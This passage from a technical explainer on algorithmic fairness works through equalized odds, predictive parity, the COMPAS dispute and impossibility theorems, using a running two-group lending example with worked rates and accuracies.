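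Equal opportunity drops the condition on FPRs, so the two groups only need equal TPRs, and each can stay on its own ROC curve. Hardt and colleagues show that when the curves are continuous, one deterministic threshold per group is enough. Equal opportunity therefore usually reduces performance less than equalized odds does. In the example, the two reduce it equally, because the best common TPRs are those between 0.533 and 0.8, where the FPRs match anyway.

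Group-blind rules do much worse under equalized odds. In the table of shares, A's negatives and B's positives have the same distribution across the cells (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2), so A's FPR equals B's TPR under any group-blind rule. Equalized odds also makes B's TPR equal to A's TPR. A's TPR then equals A's FPR, and accuracy is 0.5, no better than accepting everyone. Accuracy falls all the way to 0.5 because the example is symmetric, but it shows that a constraint that lowers a group-aware rule's accuracy by three percentage points can make a group-blind rule useless.

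### Can a deterministic rule satisfy equalized odds?

In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) ask when equalized odds is attainable with unlimited data. They show that a deterministic classifier can attain it if and only if each group receives both decisions and the accepted inputs include the same share of each group's positives and the same share of each group's negatives.

Whether a deterministic rule can give two groups the same true and false positive rates, without accepting or rejecting everyone, depends on the population. Tang and Zhang illustrate this with a single yes-or-no feature. In one group, 30 percent of negatives and 80 percent of positives have the feature. In the other, 30 percent of negatives and 80 percent of positives lack it. A deterministic rule can accept those who have the feature in the first group and those who lack it in the second, which gives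 both groups a false positive rate of 0.3 and a true positive rate of 0.8. If the first group's figures change to 40 and 60 percent, the only deterministic rules that equalise the rates are accepting everyone and rejecting everyone. Tang and Zhang drew samples of 500 people from this second population and compared two existing methods. The deterministic method had an accuracy of 0.55 and left a gap of 0.34 between the groups' rates, while the randomised method had an accuracy of 0.54 and a gap of 0.03.

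The four-cell example has 256 deterministic group-aware rules. Apart from the rules that accept everyone or nobody, only two meet the condition. One accepts only A's 0.6 cell and B's 0.4 cell, which puts both groups at (0.3, 0.3). The other accepts everyone the first rejects, which puts both groups at (0.7, 0.7). Neither rule is better than a coin toss, because its true and false positive rates are equal.

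A deterministic classifier can satisfy equalized odds when the features have no atoms, because Lyapunov's theorem then guarantees a deterministic rule for every point in a group's region. Tang and Zhang's conclusion that equalized odds is in general not attainable with a deterministic classifier is therefore too pessimistic for such features, though it is right for coarse features like these. The rule that Lyapunov's theorem guarantees may be impractical, but if two groups' ROC curves cover the same points, which Hardt and colleagues call matching curves, equalized odds needs only an ordinary threshold for each group, and the thresholds can differ. On the shared stretch of the example, A's threshold falls within the 0.6 cell and B's within the 0.4 cell, and randomisation is necessary only because these cells are indivisible.

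Tang and Zhang prove that a useful equalized-odds rule exists if randomisation is allowed and the starting classifier is informative about the label. Their proof needs the classifier to be informative within every group. Each group's region of achievable rates then extends to both sides of the diagonal, and so does the overlap between the regions.

Tang and Zhang describe a practical weakness of randomising, with reference to the credit-score study by Hardt and colleagues. An applicant who falls between two cut-offs can ask the bank to run the model again until the answer is yes. At the lower end of the shared stretch, a member of B's 0.4 cell has a 1/9 chance of a loan, which rises to 69 percent after ten independent attempts. If everyone in the cell kept trying, B would end up at (0.467, 0.8) while A stayed at (0.2, 0.533), and the rule would no longer satisfy equalized odds. A bank could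 prevent this by drawing once per person and keeping the result, but the other objection would remain, that two people with the same score and group can get different answers by chance. Tang and Zhang think high-stakes decisions call for standards for individuals as well as groups.

### Adjusting a finished classifier

A designer can train a classifier without any constraint and repair it afterwards. How well this works depends on what the designer can still access.

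Suppose the designer has only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions and can choose, for each group, how often to overturn a yes and how often to overturn a no. Hardt and colleagues show that the achievable pairs of false and true positive rates form a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), the classifier's own point and the point reached by reversing all its decisions. In the example, the unconstrained rule puts A at (0.5, 0.833) and B at (0.167, 0.5). The best point in both quadrilaterals is (0.375, 0.625), with an accuracy of 0.625.

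To get there, the designer overturns a quarter of A's acceptances and a quarter of B's rejections. Because the designer sees only the yes-or-no decisions and not the scores, the overturned acceptances include people in A's 0.8 cell, and some of the new loans go to people in B's 0.2 cell. A rule that uses the scores changes decisions only in the middle cells and reaches 0.667.

Tang and Zhang prove that adjusting a finished yes-or-no classifier can never do better than training on the features with the constraint in place, and it can do worse. Their second population is an extreme case. The base rates are 2/3 and 1/4, and the feature is too weak to change which label is more likely in either group, so the most accurate unconstrained classifier accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. It is right 70 percent of the time. Because it treats everyone within a group the same, any equalized-odds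 rule made from its decisions has a TPR equal to its FPR and is right 50 percent of the time. A rule with access to the feature can give both groups an FPR of 0.4 and a TPR of 0.6, and be right 60 percent of the time.

This doesn't apply to adjusting the score. The argument about swapping features shows that a rule derived from the optimal score and the group can match any rule trained on the features. Tang and Zhang present the two results as complementary. Hardt and colleagues also bound the loss added by using an imperfect score. Suppose that for each group and label, the share of people above any cut-off differs by at most d between the trained score and the optimal one. Then, if the loss is suitably scaled, the best equalized-odds rule based on the trained score has an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above the optimum. With d = 0.01, that is about 0.03. So a designer who plans to equalise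 rates later should keep the scores.

### Allowing a small difference

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) relaxes exact equality by letting the groups' TPRs differ by at most r, and their FPRs also differ by at most r. Each group can then have its own point in its own region, as long as the two points are that close together. Finding the most accurate pair of points is a linear program, meaning the objective and constraints are all linear, so standard software solves it quickly.

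Requiring exactly equal true and false positive rates can force every group except one to operate below its own ROC curve. In an illustration by Cruz and Hardt, allowing the rates to differ by up to 0.05 is enough for every group to operate on its curve again, and the best rule no longer randomises.

In the running example the best accuracy under a tolerance of r is

accuracy = 2/3 + r / 10, for r up to 1/3

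This is because, along the shared line, accuracy rises when the rule accepts more people from A or fewer from B. If A's FPR and TPR both rise by r, the rule accepts 60r more positives and 40r more negatives, a net gain of 20r correct decisions out of 200. Lowering both of B's rates by r gives the same gain, as does any split of r between the two groups. At r = 1/3, both groups are at their own best points and accuracy returns to 0.70.

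A tolerance of 1/30, or about 0.033, is enough to make randomisation unnecessary. The rule can accept the top two cells from A and the top three from B, which gives (0.5, 0.833) and (0.467, 0.8) and an accuracy of 0.67. This is the same group-aware rule that cut the gap in selection rates to 0.10. Accepting one cell from A and two from B works equally well. With a tolerance of 0.05, a randomised rule could do slightly better than either, but few banks would randomise decisions to get one more correct decision per 600 people.

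Some designers don't know which threshold the user of a score will choose, so Vummintala and colleagues require the groups' points to be close at every threshold. In one version, the difference in FPRs plus the difference in TPRs may not exceed a fixed tolerance. Their method lowers the better group's ROC curve until the condition holds, while reducing the area under the curve as little as possible. The example's scores are far from meeting such a condition. With the same threshold for both groups, the summed differences are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5 when the rule accepts one, two and three cells.

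Tolerances also allow a classifier to meet several standards together. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, choose a point for each group within its ROC region so that selection rates, TPRs, FPRs and the share of positives among the accepted all differ between groups by at most 0.05. The share of positives among the accepted is a ratio, which makes the problem nonlinear. They therefore fix a central value for this ratio, solve the resulting linear program, and repeat for a range of central values.

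The method lowered accuracy from 0.68 to 0.61 on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants and reoffending, and from 0.79 to 0.69 on ACSIncome, which contains US census data on income. Most of this loss seems unavoidable with the available scores, since a benchmark that used the test labels reached only 0.62 and 0.69. A method aimed at equalized odds alone lost about one percentage point of accuracy on each dataset, but it left gaps between the groups of 0.14 and 0.33 in the share of positives among those accepted.

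## What do different base rates rule out?

The identity from the first section ties each group's rates to its base rate:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

In the example, A's base rate is 0.60 and B's is 0.40, so the same TPR and FPR give the two groups different selection rates. The best-known impossibility results in the field follow from this in a few lines of algebra.

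### What moves when the base rate moves

Suppose A's base rate falls from 0.60 to 0.40, but each cell keeps the same share of A's positives (the people who repay) and the same share of A's negatives (the people who default). A's ROC curve then does not move, so accepting only the top cell still gives the point (0.2, 0.533).

The selection rate at that point does change, from 0.40 to 0.33. The scores fall too, because every cell now contains fewer positives for each negative. The top cell's score drops from 0.8 to 0.64 and the second cell's from 0.6 to 0.4. The most accurate rule accepted both cells before but now accepts only the top one.

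The same thing can be read off the ROC plot. Accuracy is base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR), so all points with the same accuracy lie on a straight line with this slope:

slope of the equal-accuracy line = (1 − base rate) / base rate

The best rule accepts every cell whose segment of the ROC curve is steeper than the line. A's segments have slopes of 2.67, 1, 0.44 and 0.17. With a base rate of 0.60, the line has a slope of 0.67, so two cells qualify. With a base rate of 0.40, it has a slope of 1.5, so only one does. The most accurate rule would reject everyone if the base rate fell below 3/11 and accept everyone if it rose above 6/7. Weighting a false positive k times as heavily as a false negative multiplies the line's slope by k, which follows from the loss function that Reich and Vijaykumar minimise.

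### Equal error rates make selection rates unequal

Under equalized odds, subtracting B's identity from A's gives

gap in selection rates = difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

At the equalized-odds point (0.2, 0.533), A's selection rate is 0.40 and B's is 0.33. The gap of 0.067 is the difference in base rates (0.2) times TPR − FPR (0.333), so it disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR = FPR, which makes the rule no better than random guessing. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, prove the corresponding result for accuracy. When base rates differ, the best classifier that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds is no more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) has a version for features instead of decisions. Removing all information about the group from the features, both overall and among people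 with the same label, leaves nothing that predicts the label.

Exact equality in both standards is expensive, but coming close to both is much cheaper. At the point above, the rule accepts each member of B's 0.4 cell with probability 1/9. Raising that probability to 1/3 lifts B's selection rate to 0.40, so demographic parity holds. B's TPR and FPR are then each 0.067 higher than A's, and accuracy slips from 0.667 to 0.66. Probabilities between 1/9 and 1/3 divide the 0.067 between the two standards. More generally, if B's TPR and FPR both exceed A's by the same amount,

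gap in selection rates + gap in error rates = 0.2 × (A's TPR − A's FPR)

The sum can shrink only if the rule becomes less informative. Halving the sum to 0.033 lowers accuracy to about 0.58, halfway to that of a coin toss. Chai and colleagues calculate this kind of trade-off by setting a minimum accuracy and a maximum violation of equalized odds, then minimizing the gap in selection rates. Each minimum accuracy gives a different frontier between equalized odds and equal selection rates.

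Demographic parity limits accuracy even without requiring equalized odds. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) describes an earlier result that when base rates differ, a classifier with equal selection rates must make a large error on at least one group. A rule that accepts 50 people from a group with 60 positives misses at least 10 of them, so a group's error rate is at least the distance between its selection rate and its base rate. With equal selection rates, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 0.2. The best rule's error rates under demographic parity add up to 0.68, so most of its mistakes come from uninformative features rather than the base rates.

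### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between error rates and predictive values became famous through COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending from the first section, which scores defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked whether the defendants were arrested again within two years. The method is in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts any score above "low", meaning 5 or more, as a high-risk flag. Being "accepted" here means being flagged. ProPublica's counts give these rates:

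| Quantity | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (flagged) | 59% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended among the flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended among the unflagged | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica concluded from the gap in false positive rates that COMPAS was biased. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, answered that the tool was about equally accurate for both groups, and that flagged defendants reoffended at nearly the same rate in both.

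Four groups of researchers then showed independently that a tool could not satisfy both sides, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. The shortest argument is by Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of actual positives among the people a classifier accepts. Out of a whole group, the accepted positives make up base rate × TPR and the accepted negatives make up (1 − base rate) × FPR. The ratio of the first to the second is PPV / (1 − PPV). Rearranging gives

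FPR = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same TPR and the same FPR. The one exception is a rule with no false positives, which has a PPV of 1 in both groups.

The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS gap the base rates can explain. Over all defendants, the PPV was 61 percent and the TPR was 63 percent. If the tool had had these values for both races, its FPR would still have been 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The actual FPRs, 45 and 23 percent, are somewhat further apart because the TPRs also differed.

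A classifier can instead have equal error rates and let the PPV differ between groups. According to ProPublica, Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. The PPV stayed at 59 percent for white defendants but rose from 63 to 69 percent for Black defendants, so a flag no longer meant the same thing for both groups. In the running example, the PPV at the equalized-odds point (0.2, 0.533) is 0.80 in A and 0.64 in B.

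Chouldechova's paper also shows how unequal error rates lead to unequal penalties when flagged defendants are punished more harshly. The difference in average penalty between two sets of defendants is the extra penalty for being flagged multiplied by the difference in how often they are flagged. If a flag added a year to a sentence, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants.

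### A data error that changed only the base rate

A mistake in ProPublica's dataset shows what a base rate does and does not affect. To follow everyone for two years, ProPublica should have dropped all defendants screened after April 1, 2014. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that it dropped only the ones among them who had not reoffended. The dataset therefore has 998 too many reoffenders, and its reoffending rate is 45 percent instead of 36 percent.

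The overall FPR is 32 percent in both versions of the data, because the extra people all reoffended. The TPR hardly changes, because COMPAS flagged 62 percent of the extra reoffenders and 63 percent of the others. But after the correction, the PPV drops from 61 to 52 percent, and the share of reoffenders among the unflagged from 31 to 24 percent.

The correction lowers the base rates to 43 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for white defendants. ProPublica's central finding still holds, because the FPRs don't change. Northpointe's defence becomes a little weaker, with PPVs of 55 and 49 percent instead of 63 and 59. The correction also shrinks COMPAS's advantage over calling everyone low-risk. In the original data, COMPAS was right about 65 percent of defendants, while calling everyone low-risk would have been right about 55 percent. In the corrected data, the figures are 66 and 64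 percent.

### The theorem for risk scores

COMPAS produces scores, and the yes-or-no flag comes later. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, therefore state their theorem for scores, with three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the members of each group who receive a score of s, a share s are positives.
- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average score in both groups.
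- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the features allow perfect prediction.

The proof needs one equation. Let x be the average score of negatives and y the average score of positives. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − base rate) × x + base rate × y = base rate

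If both balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in the two groups. Groups with different base rates give different lines in x and y, which cross only at x = 0 and y = 1. Every negative then has a score of 0 and every positive a score of 1, which is perfect prediction.

The cells' scores in the example are calibrated, so they must fail at least one of the balance conditions, and they fail both. People who would repay have an average score of 0.67 in A and 0.50 in B. People who would default have an average score of 0.50 in A and 0.33 in B, so those who would repay in B have the same average score as those who would default in A.

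A second theorem shows that if the three conditions hold up to a small error, the base rates must be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect. With the example's base rates, if negatives have an average score of 0.3 in both groups, the equation requires the positives' averages to be 0.80 in A and 0.55 in B. If the negatives' average is 0.03, the positives' averages are 0.98 and 0.955, which is close to balance, but very few real predictors are that good.

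The theorem allows randomisation, covers yes-or-no classifiers as the case with two scores, and applies to human judges as well as software. The model assumes that group membership adds no information once the features are known, but this does not make the theorem less general, because the features may include the group. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend any of the conditions over the others.

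The remaining conflict is between demographic parity and predictive parity. A group's base rate is also an average of the shares of positives among the accepted and among the rejected:

base rate = selection rate × PPV + (1 − selection rate) × share of positives among the rejected

If all three quantities on the right are equal across groups, the base rates must be equal too. This holds even for a perfect predictor, which selects each group at its own base rate. But the conflict disappears when predictive parity covers only the accepted. A lender could accept ten people from each group, all from the 0.8 cell, giving both groups a selection rate of 0.10 and a PPV of 0.80. Among the rejected, 58 percent would repay in A and 36 percent in B.

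### Calibrated scores that lead to equal error rates

The impossibility theorems apply both calibration and equalized odds to the same output. Reich and Vijaykumar instead require the score to be calibrated and the decision based on it to satisfy equalized odds. They assume that the decision maker sees only the score and perhaps the group, and accepts everyone whose score is at or above a known cut-off. The score's designer may use all the features and group membership, and may randomise.

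They prove that a set of decisions can come from a calibrated score in this way exactly when, in each group, the PPV is at least the cut-off and the share of positives among the rejected is below it. Calibration makes these conditions necessary, because accepted people have scores at or above the cut-off and rejected people have scores below it. Conversely, if the conditions hold, the designer can get such a score by giving each accepted person their group's PPV and each rejected person the share of positives among their group's rejected.

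This works in the example with a cut-off of 1/2. The equalized-odds rule at (0.2, 0.533) leads to these scores:

| | Score of the accepted | Score of the rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Group B | 0.64 | 0.28 |

All four scores are calibrated. A bank that accepts everyone who scores at least 1/2, regardless of group, gives both groups the same TPR and FPR. Such a score exists for any cut-off between about 0.36 and 0.64, though different cut-offs may need different equalized-odds rules. The lender who needs a score of 6/7 and one with a cut-off of 1/3 are both outside this range. For them, a calibrated score gives both groups equal rates only if it leads to accepting everyone or rejecting everyone.

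The scores in the table discard information. B's members in the 0.8 cell have a score of 0.64, although the features show that 80 percent of them would repay. A bank that could see the cells would have a reason to ignore the score and go back to its own rule. Reich and Vijaykumar reduce this loss of information by searching for the calibrated score closest to the original that still produces the required decisions. In their lending test, which used a US household survey, requiring equal TPRs for more and less educated applicants raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532, and adding calibration did not raise it further. On COMPAS, with a cut-off of 0.54, their method removed the differences in error rates between races and kept the scores calibrated.

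This is consistent with the theorems. The decisions in the example still have PPVs of 0.80 and 0.64, so they fail predictive parity, and the scores fail both balance conditions. A judge or bank that relies only on the label "accepted" will be right more often about one group than about the other.

### Which predictive values are achievable?

A designer who prefers predictive parity to equal error rates needs a different plot. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* plots the PPV against the false omission rate (FOR), which is the share of actual positives among the rejected. A good rule has a high PPV and a low FOR. The analysis assumes a finite number of scores that are calibrated within each group, and a classifier that knows the group and may randomise.

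For a fixed selection rate, all achievable pairs of PPV and FOR in a group lie on a straight line through the point where both equal the base rate, which is the result of accepting people at random. The best pair on each line comes from accepting the highest scores first. Mixing this rule with random acceptance at the same selection rate gives the pairs between the best pair and the random one. The region of achievable pairs is usually not convex, unlike the ROC region, because the selection rate is in the denominator of the PPV.

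Predictive parity requires a (PPV, FOR) pair that lies in both groups' regions. The PPV must be above both base rates and the FOR must be below both, which in the example means a PPV above 0.60 and an FOR below 0.40. The regions might not overlap. For instance, if nobody in B had a score above 0.6, no rule that accepts some people and rejects others in both groups could satisfy predictive parity.

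As it is, the regions overlap, and one of the two most accurate pairs in the overlap is a PPV of 0.67 with an FOR of 0.29. Group B already has these values under the unconstrained rule. Group A reaches them if the rule also accepts each member of its 0.4 cell with probability 0.625. The table compares this rule with the others.

| Rule | Selection rates (A, B) | TPR (A, B) | FPR (A, B) | PPV (A, B) | FOR (A, B) | Accuracy |
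|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.83, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.17 | 0.71, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Predictive parity | 0.825, 0.30 | 0.92, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.17 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Equalized odds | 0.40, 0.33 | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.64 | 0.47, 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Demographic parity | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.53, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.27 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.47, 0.27 | 0.66 |

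Predictive parity reduces accuracy the least here, but it makes every other gap wider than with no constraint. One optimal rule lowers A's PPV to B's level by accepting more people from A, which already had the higher selection rate. The other leaves A's decisions unchanged and accepts fewer people from B, with the same accuracy and a similar effect on the gaps.

On COMPAS data, the most accurate rule that satisfies predictive parity had an accuracy of 0.677, compared with 0.681 without the constraint. It was very close to a rule that flags white defendants with a score of 7 or more and all others with a score of 6 or more. A designer could also look for the rule that satisfies predictive parity and deviates least from equalized odds, but on this dataset that was the same rule.

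### A frontier between calibration and equalized odds

A designer can also relax both equalized odds and calibration slightly. Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how far a predictor is from each standard and ask which combinations of the two distances are achievable. For equalized odds, they compare the predictions for a group's members with a given label to the predictions for everyone with that label, and average the difference over groups and labels. For calibration, they compare the share of positives among a group's members who receive a given prediction with the share among everyone who receives it.

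Total variation distance is one allowed measure of deviation. At one extreme in the example, a predictor that gives everyone the same output satisfies equalized odds perfectly but deviates from calibration by 0.10 under this measure, because each group's base rate is 0.10 away from the overall base rate of 0.50. At the other extreme, a predictor that outputs each person's cell is perfectly calibrated but deviates from equalized odds by 0.16.

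A designer can reach every combination on the straight line between these two by reporting the cell for a random part of the population and "no information" for the rest. An even split gives deviations of 0.05 and 0.08. Other predictors may do better, so the line is only an upper limit on the smallest achievable deviations. Benger and Ligett prove that the lower boundary of the achievable region is convex and never rises as the allowed deviation from equalized odds grows, so it is a Pareto frontier. They infer that relaxing calibration slightly may improve equalized odds by a relatively large amount.

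The result covers predictors with any finite number of outputs. The mixture above needs a separate output for "no information" so that users can distinguish it from a report of a cell. A predictor limited to yes or no may not reach every point on the frontier. The frontier also doesn't measure accuracy, so two predictors with the same pair of deviations may differ in how well they predict the label.

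The impossibility does not always hold when the label has more than two values. In one of Benger and Ligett's examples, the label is the exact sequence of three coin tosses, and the two groups use coins with different chances of heads. A predictor that reports only the number of heads satisfies both standards exactly, even though that number often doesn't determine the sequence. This works because, once the number of heads is known, the sequence gives no further information about the group.

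The frontier reaches perfect calibration only if group membership adds nothing to the prediction once the features are known. The four cells meet this condition because each has the same score in both groups. Benger and Ligett prove that no predictor can be calibrated within both groups if its features contain less information about the group than the label does. In the simplest case, a lender has no features and must give everyone the same score, and a score of 0.5 is too low for A and too high for B.

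## How do the features, and the way the input space is divided, change the frontier?

The four cells of the example depend on which features the bank collects and how finely it records them. A bank that asks for more documents can split a cell into smaller ones, and a bank that records income in broad bands merges several cells into one. Splitting and merging cells both change which rates a classifier can achieve.

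### Score distributions

A group-aware rule needs only each person's score and group, so the features matter only through each group's score distribution, the share of the group at each score. The mean of this distribution is the group's base rate. Better features spread the scores out but don't change the mean, because the same people will repay regardless of what the bank knows about them.

Suppose 60 of a group's 100 members would repay, and the bank can buy one of two sets of features.

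| | Narrow scores | Wide scores |
|---|---|---|
| People at each score | 50 at 0.7, 50 at 0.5 | 50 at 0.9, 50 at 0.3 |
| Mean score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (FPR, TPR) if the bank accepts the better half | (0.375, 0.583) | (0.125, 0.75) |
| Best accuracy | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Each ROC curve runs in two straight segments from (0, 0) through the point in the table to (1, 1), so the curve for the wide scores is higher everywhere between the endpoints. With the narrow scores, the bank can do no better than accept everyone.

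Differences in the spread of scores can create large gaps even between groups with the same base rate. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (Garg, Kim and Reingold, 2019) describes two groups, with half of each group able to repay a loan. Scores in the first group are all 0 or 1, and scores in the second are all 0.5. A lender with a cut-off of 0.7 accepts every creditworthy member of the first group and nobody from the second, although both sets of scores are calibrated.

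Garg and colleagues measure this spread with a quantity they call information content:

information content = 1 − 4 × average of score × (1 − score)

Information content is 0 if everyone has a score of 0.5 and 1 if every score is 0 or 1. In the running example it is 0.20 for both groups. But we can't tell which features are better from a single number. Garg and colleagues compare two scores for a population with a base rate of 1/2. The first gives 40 percent of people a score of 3/4 and the rest 1/3. The second gives 75 percent of people a score of 2/3 and the rest 0, and its information content is twice as high (0.33 against 0.17). Yet a lender with a cut-off of 0.7 can use only the first score. Nobody reaches 0.7 on the second, so its extra information is only about people the lender would reject anyway.

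The frontier for group-blind rules depends on which members of A share a cell with which members of B, as well as on each group's score distribution. Suppose the features put members of A who score 0.8 in the same cell as members of B who score 0.2, members of A who score 0.6 with members of B who score 0.4, and so on. Each group's score distribution is unchanged, and a group-aware rule still has an accuracy of 0.70. But every cell now contains equal numbers of A and B, and half the people in it would repay, so no group-blind rule can have an accuracy above 0.50.

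### Blackwell's theorem

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every purpose. Wang and colleagues apply his result to fairness. They represent a set of features as four probability distributions of those features, one each for A's positives, A's negatives, B's positives and B's negatives. One set is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker using it can achieve every combination of expected losses that is achievable with the other.

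Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when some random transformation, called a garbling, turns the better features into the worse ones. Merging cells, deleting a feature and adding noise are all garblings. One direction of the theorem is easy to see, because a designer with the better features can always garble them and then apply a rule made for the worse ones. Every combination of rates achievable with the worse features therefore remains available, so more informative features never shrink the achievable region.

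Within one group, one set of features is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense if its ROC curve is nowhere lower. The curves for the two scores that Garg and colleagues compare cross, so neither score is more informative. Wang and colleagues point out that more informative features always have higher mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, but that features with higher mutual information are not always more informative.

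The theorem also provides a test of whether a proposed set of rates is achievable. The test assigns each decision a reward that depends on the person's group and label. A classifier gets the highest possible average reward by choosing the decision with the higher expected reward in each cell. If the proposed rates would give a higher average, no classifier can achieve them. For example, with a reward of 1 for each correct decision and 0 otherwise, the highest possible average in the four cells is 0.70, so rates that imply an accuracy above 0.70 are impossible. Rates that pass this test for every possible choice of rewards are achievable.

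Each reward scheme gives a constraint on the rates. There are infinitely many schemes, so the algorithm adds their constraints one at a time. At each step, it finds the most accurate rates that meet the fairness constraint and those added so far, then adds the constraint that these rates violate most. If it stops early, the result is an upper bound on the frontier.

### Merging and splitting cells

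Suppose the bank merges the example's two middle cells. The merged cell holds 50 people from each group, and half of its members would repay (26 from A and 24 from B). Suppose instead the bank keeps the four cells and buys a new feature that splits the 0.4 cell in half. The feature separates B's members in that cell into 15 with a score of 0.7 and 15 with a score of 0.1, but A's members have a score of 0.4 in both halves. The table gives the most accurate rule in each case.

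| Cells | Rule | Selection rates (A, B) | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | Group-blind or group-aware | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Middle cells merged | Group-blind | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Middle cells merged | Group-aware | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Third cell split | Group-blind | 0.80, 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Third cell split | Group-aware | 0.70, 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

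Merging lowers the group-blind rule's accuracy by 0.05 and narrows the gap by 0.10. The bank could also accept the merged cell, which gives rates of 0.90 and 0.60 with the same gap and accuracy. But merging gives the bank no new options. With the original four cells, it could already have accepted only the top one, which gives the same rates of 0.40 and 0.10.

After the split, the better half of the third cell contains 10 people from A with a score of 0.4 and 15 from B with a score of 0.7. Since 58 percent of them would repay, the group-blind rule accepts them all. Overall accuracy rises and the gap narrows, so the original rule is no longer on the frontier of accuracy against the gap. Accuracy in B rises from 0.70 to 0.76, but accuracy in A falls to 0.68 because the rule now accepts ten people from A who are more likely to default than repay.

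Better features can widen the gap. Splitting the merged cells back into the original four widens it from 0.30 to 0.40. If the new feature had separated A's members instead of B's, the most accurate group-aware rule would have accepted ten more people from A and no more from B, for a gap of 0.50. The enlarged region still contains every point it had before, but a designer who cares only about accuracy may move to a point with more disparity.

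### What a finer score guarantees

Garg and colleagues prove a result about group-aware rules that uses refinements. A new calibrated score refines an old one if, among people with the same old score, the new scores average to the old one. Splitting B's third cell is a refinement, since 0.7 and 0.1 average to 0.4.

At any fixed selection rate, accepting the highest refined scores gives a TPR and a PPV at least as high as accepting the highest original scores, and an FPR at least as low. Suppose the bank accepts 45 of B's members. With the original cells, it must pick 15 people from the 0.4 cell at random, which gives a TPR of 0.65, an FPR of 0.32 and a PPV of 0.58. After the split, the TPR is 0.76, the FPR is 0.24 and the PPV is 0.68.

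Refinement therefore never hurts a designer who optimises one aim while limiting the others. The aims can be the lender's utility, the benefit to a disadvantaged group, or the gap in selection rates, TPRs or FPRs. The theorem assumes that both scores are calibrated within each group and that the lender may set a separate threshold for each group, randomising at the threshold if necessary. The new score must also refine the old one within each group, because a score that refines another over the whole population can still lose all information about one group, as an example by Garg and colleagues shows.

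They conclude that refinement lowers the "cost of fairness", but this depends on how one measures the cost. They measure it against a fixed benchmark, the utility of an unconstrained lender who knows the true probabilities. If one instead compares the best rules with and without the constraint on the same features, refinement can raise or lower the difference. In the example, splitting B's third cell raises the best accuracy under demographic parity to 0.705, which reduces the difference from 0.04 to 0.025. If the bank could predict perfectly, the difference would be 0.10 because the base rates differ, but accuracy under parity would be 0.90. A larger cost in this sense is therefore no reason to avoid better data.

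The theorem concerns the best rule for a stated aim. A lender who maximises profit with a refined score may benefit a disadvantaged group less than with the original score, so Garg and colleagues advise including any minimum benefit explicitly in the optimisation.

### Simple rules

Banks and courts often prefer rules that use only a few features, because people can understand and check them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that such rules reduce fairness as well as accuracy. In their model, a decision maker ranks applicants and admits a fixed share of them. Efficiency is the average value of those admitted, such as their probability of repaying, and equity is the share of them from the disadvantaged group. A simplified rule sorts applicants into cells and ranks the cells by their true average value.

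These results depend on four conditions. Once all the features are known, group membership must make no difference to an applicant's value. Every combination of features must occur in both groups. The ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants must rise with value throughout the range, which is a stronger requirement than the advantaged group having a higher average. There must also be no coincidental ties between the average values of different sets of applicants. The running example meets all but the last condition, and tiny changes to its scores would remove the ties.

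One theorem covers rules whose cells each fix the values of some features and leave the others open, as in a short decision tree, provided that at least one cell groups people with different values. For every such rule, another rule is at least as efficient and as equitable at every admission rate, and strictly better on both counts at some rate. The proof relies on finding a cell that contains either above-average members of the disadvantaged group, whom the new rule can move up the ranking, or below-average members of the advantaged group, whom it can move down.

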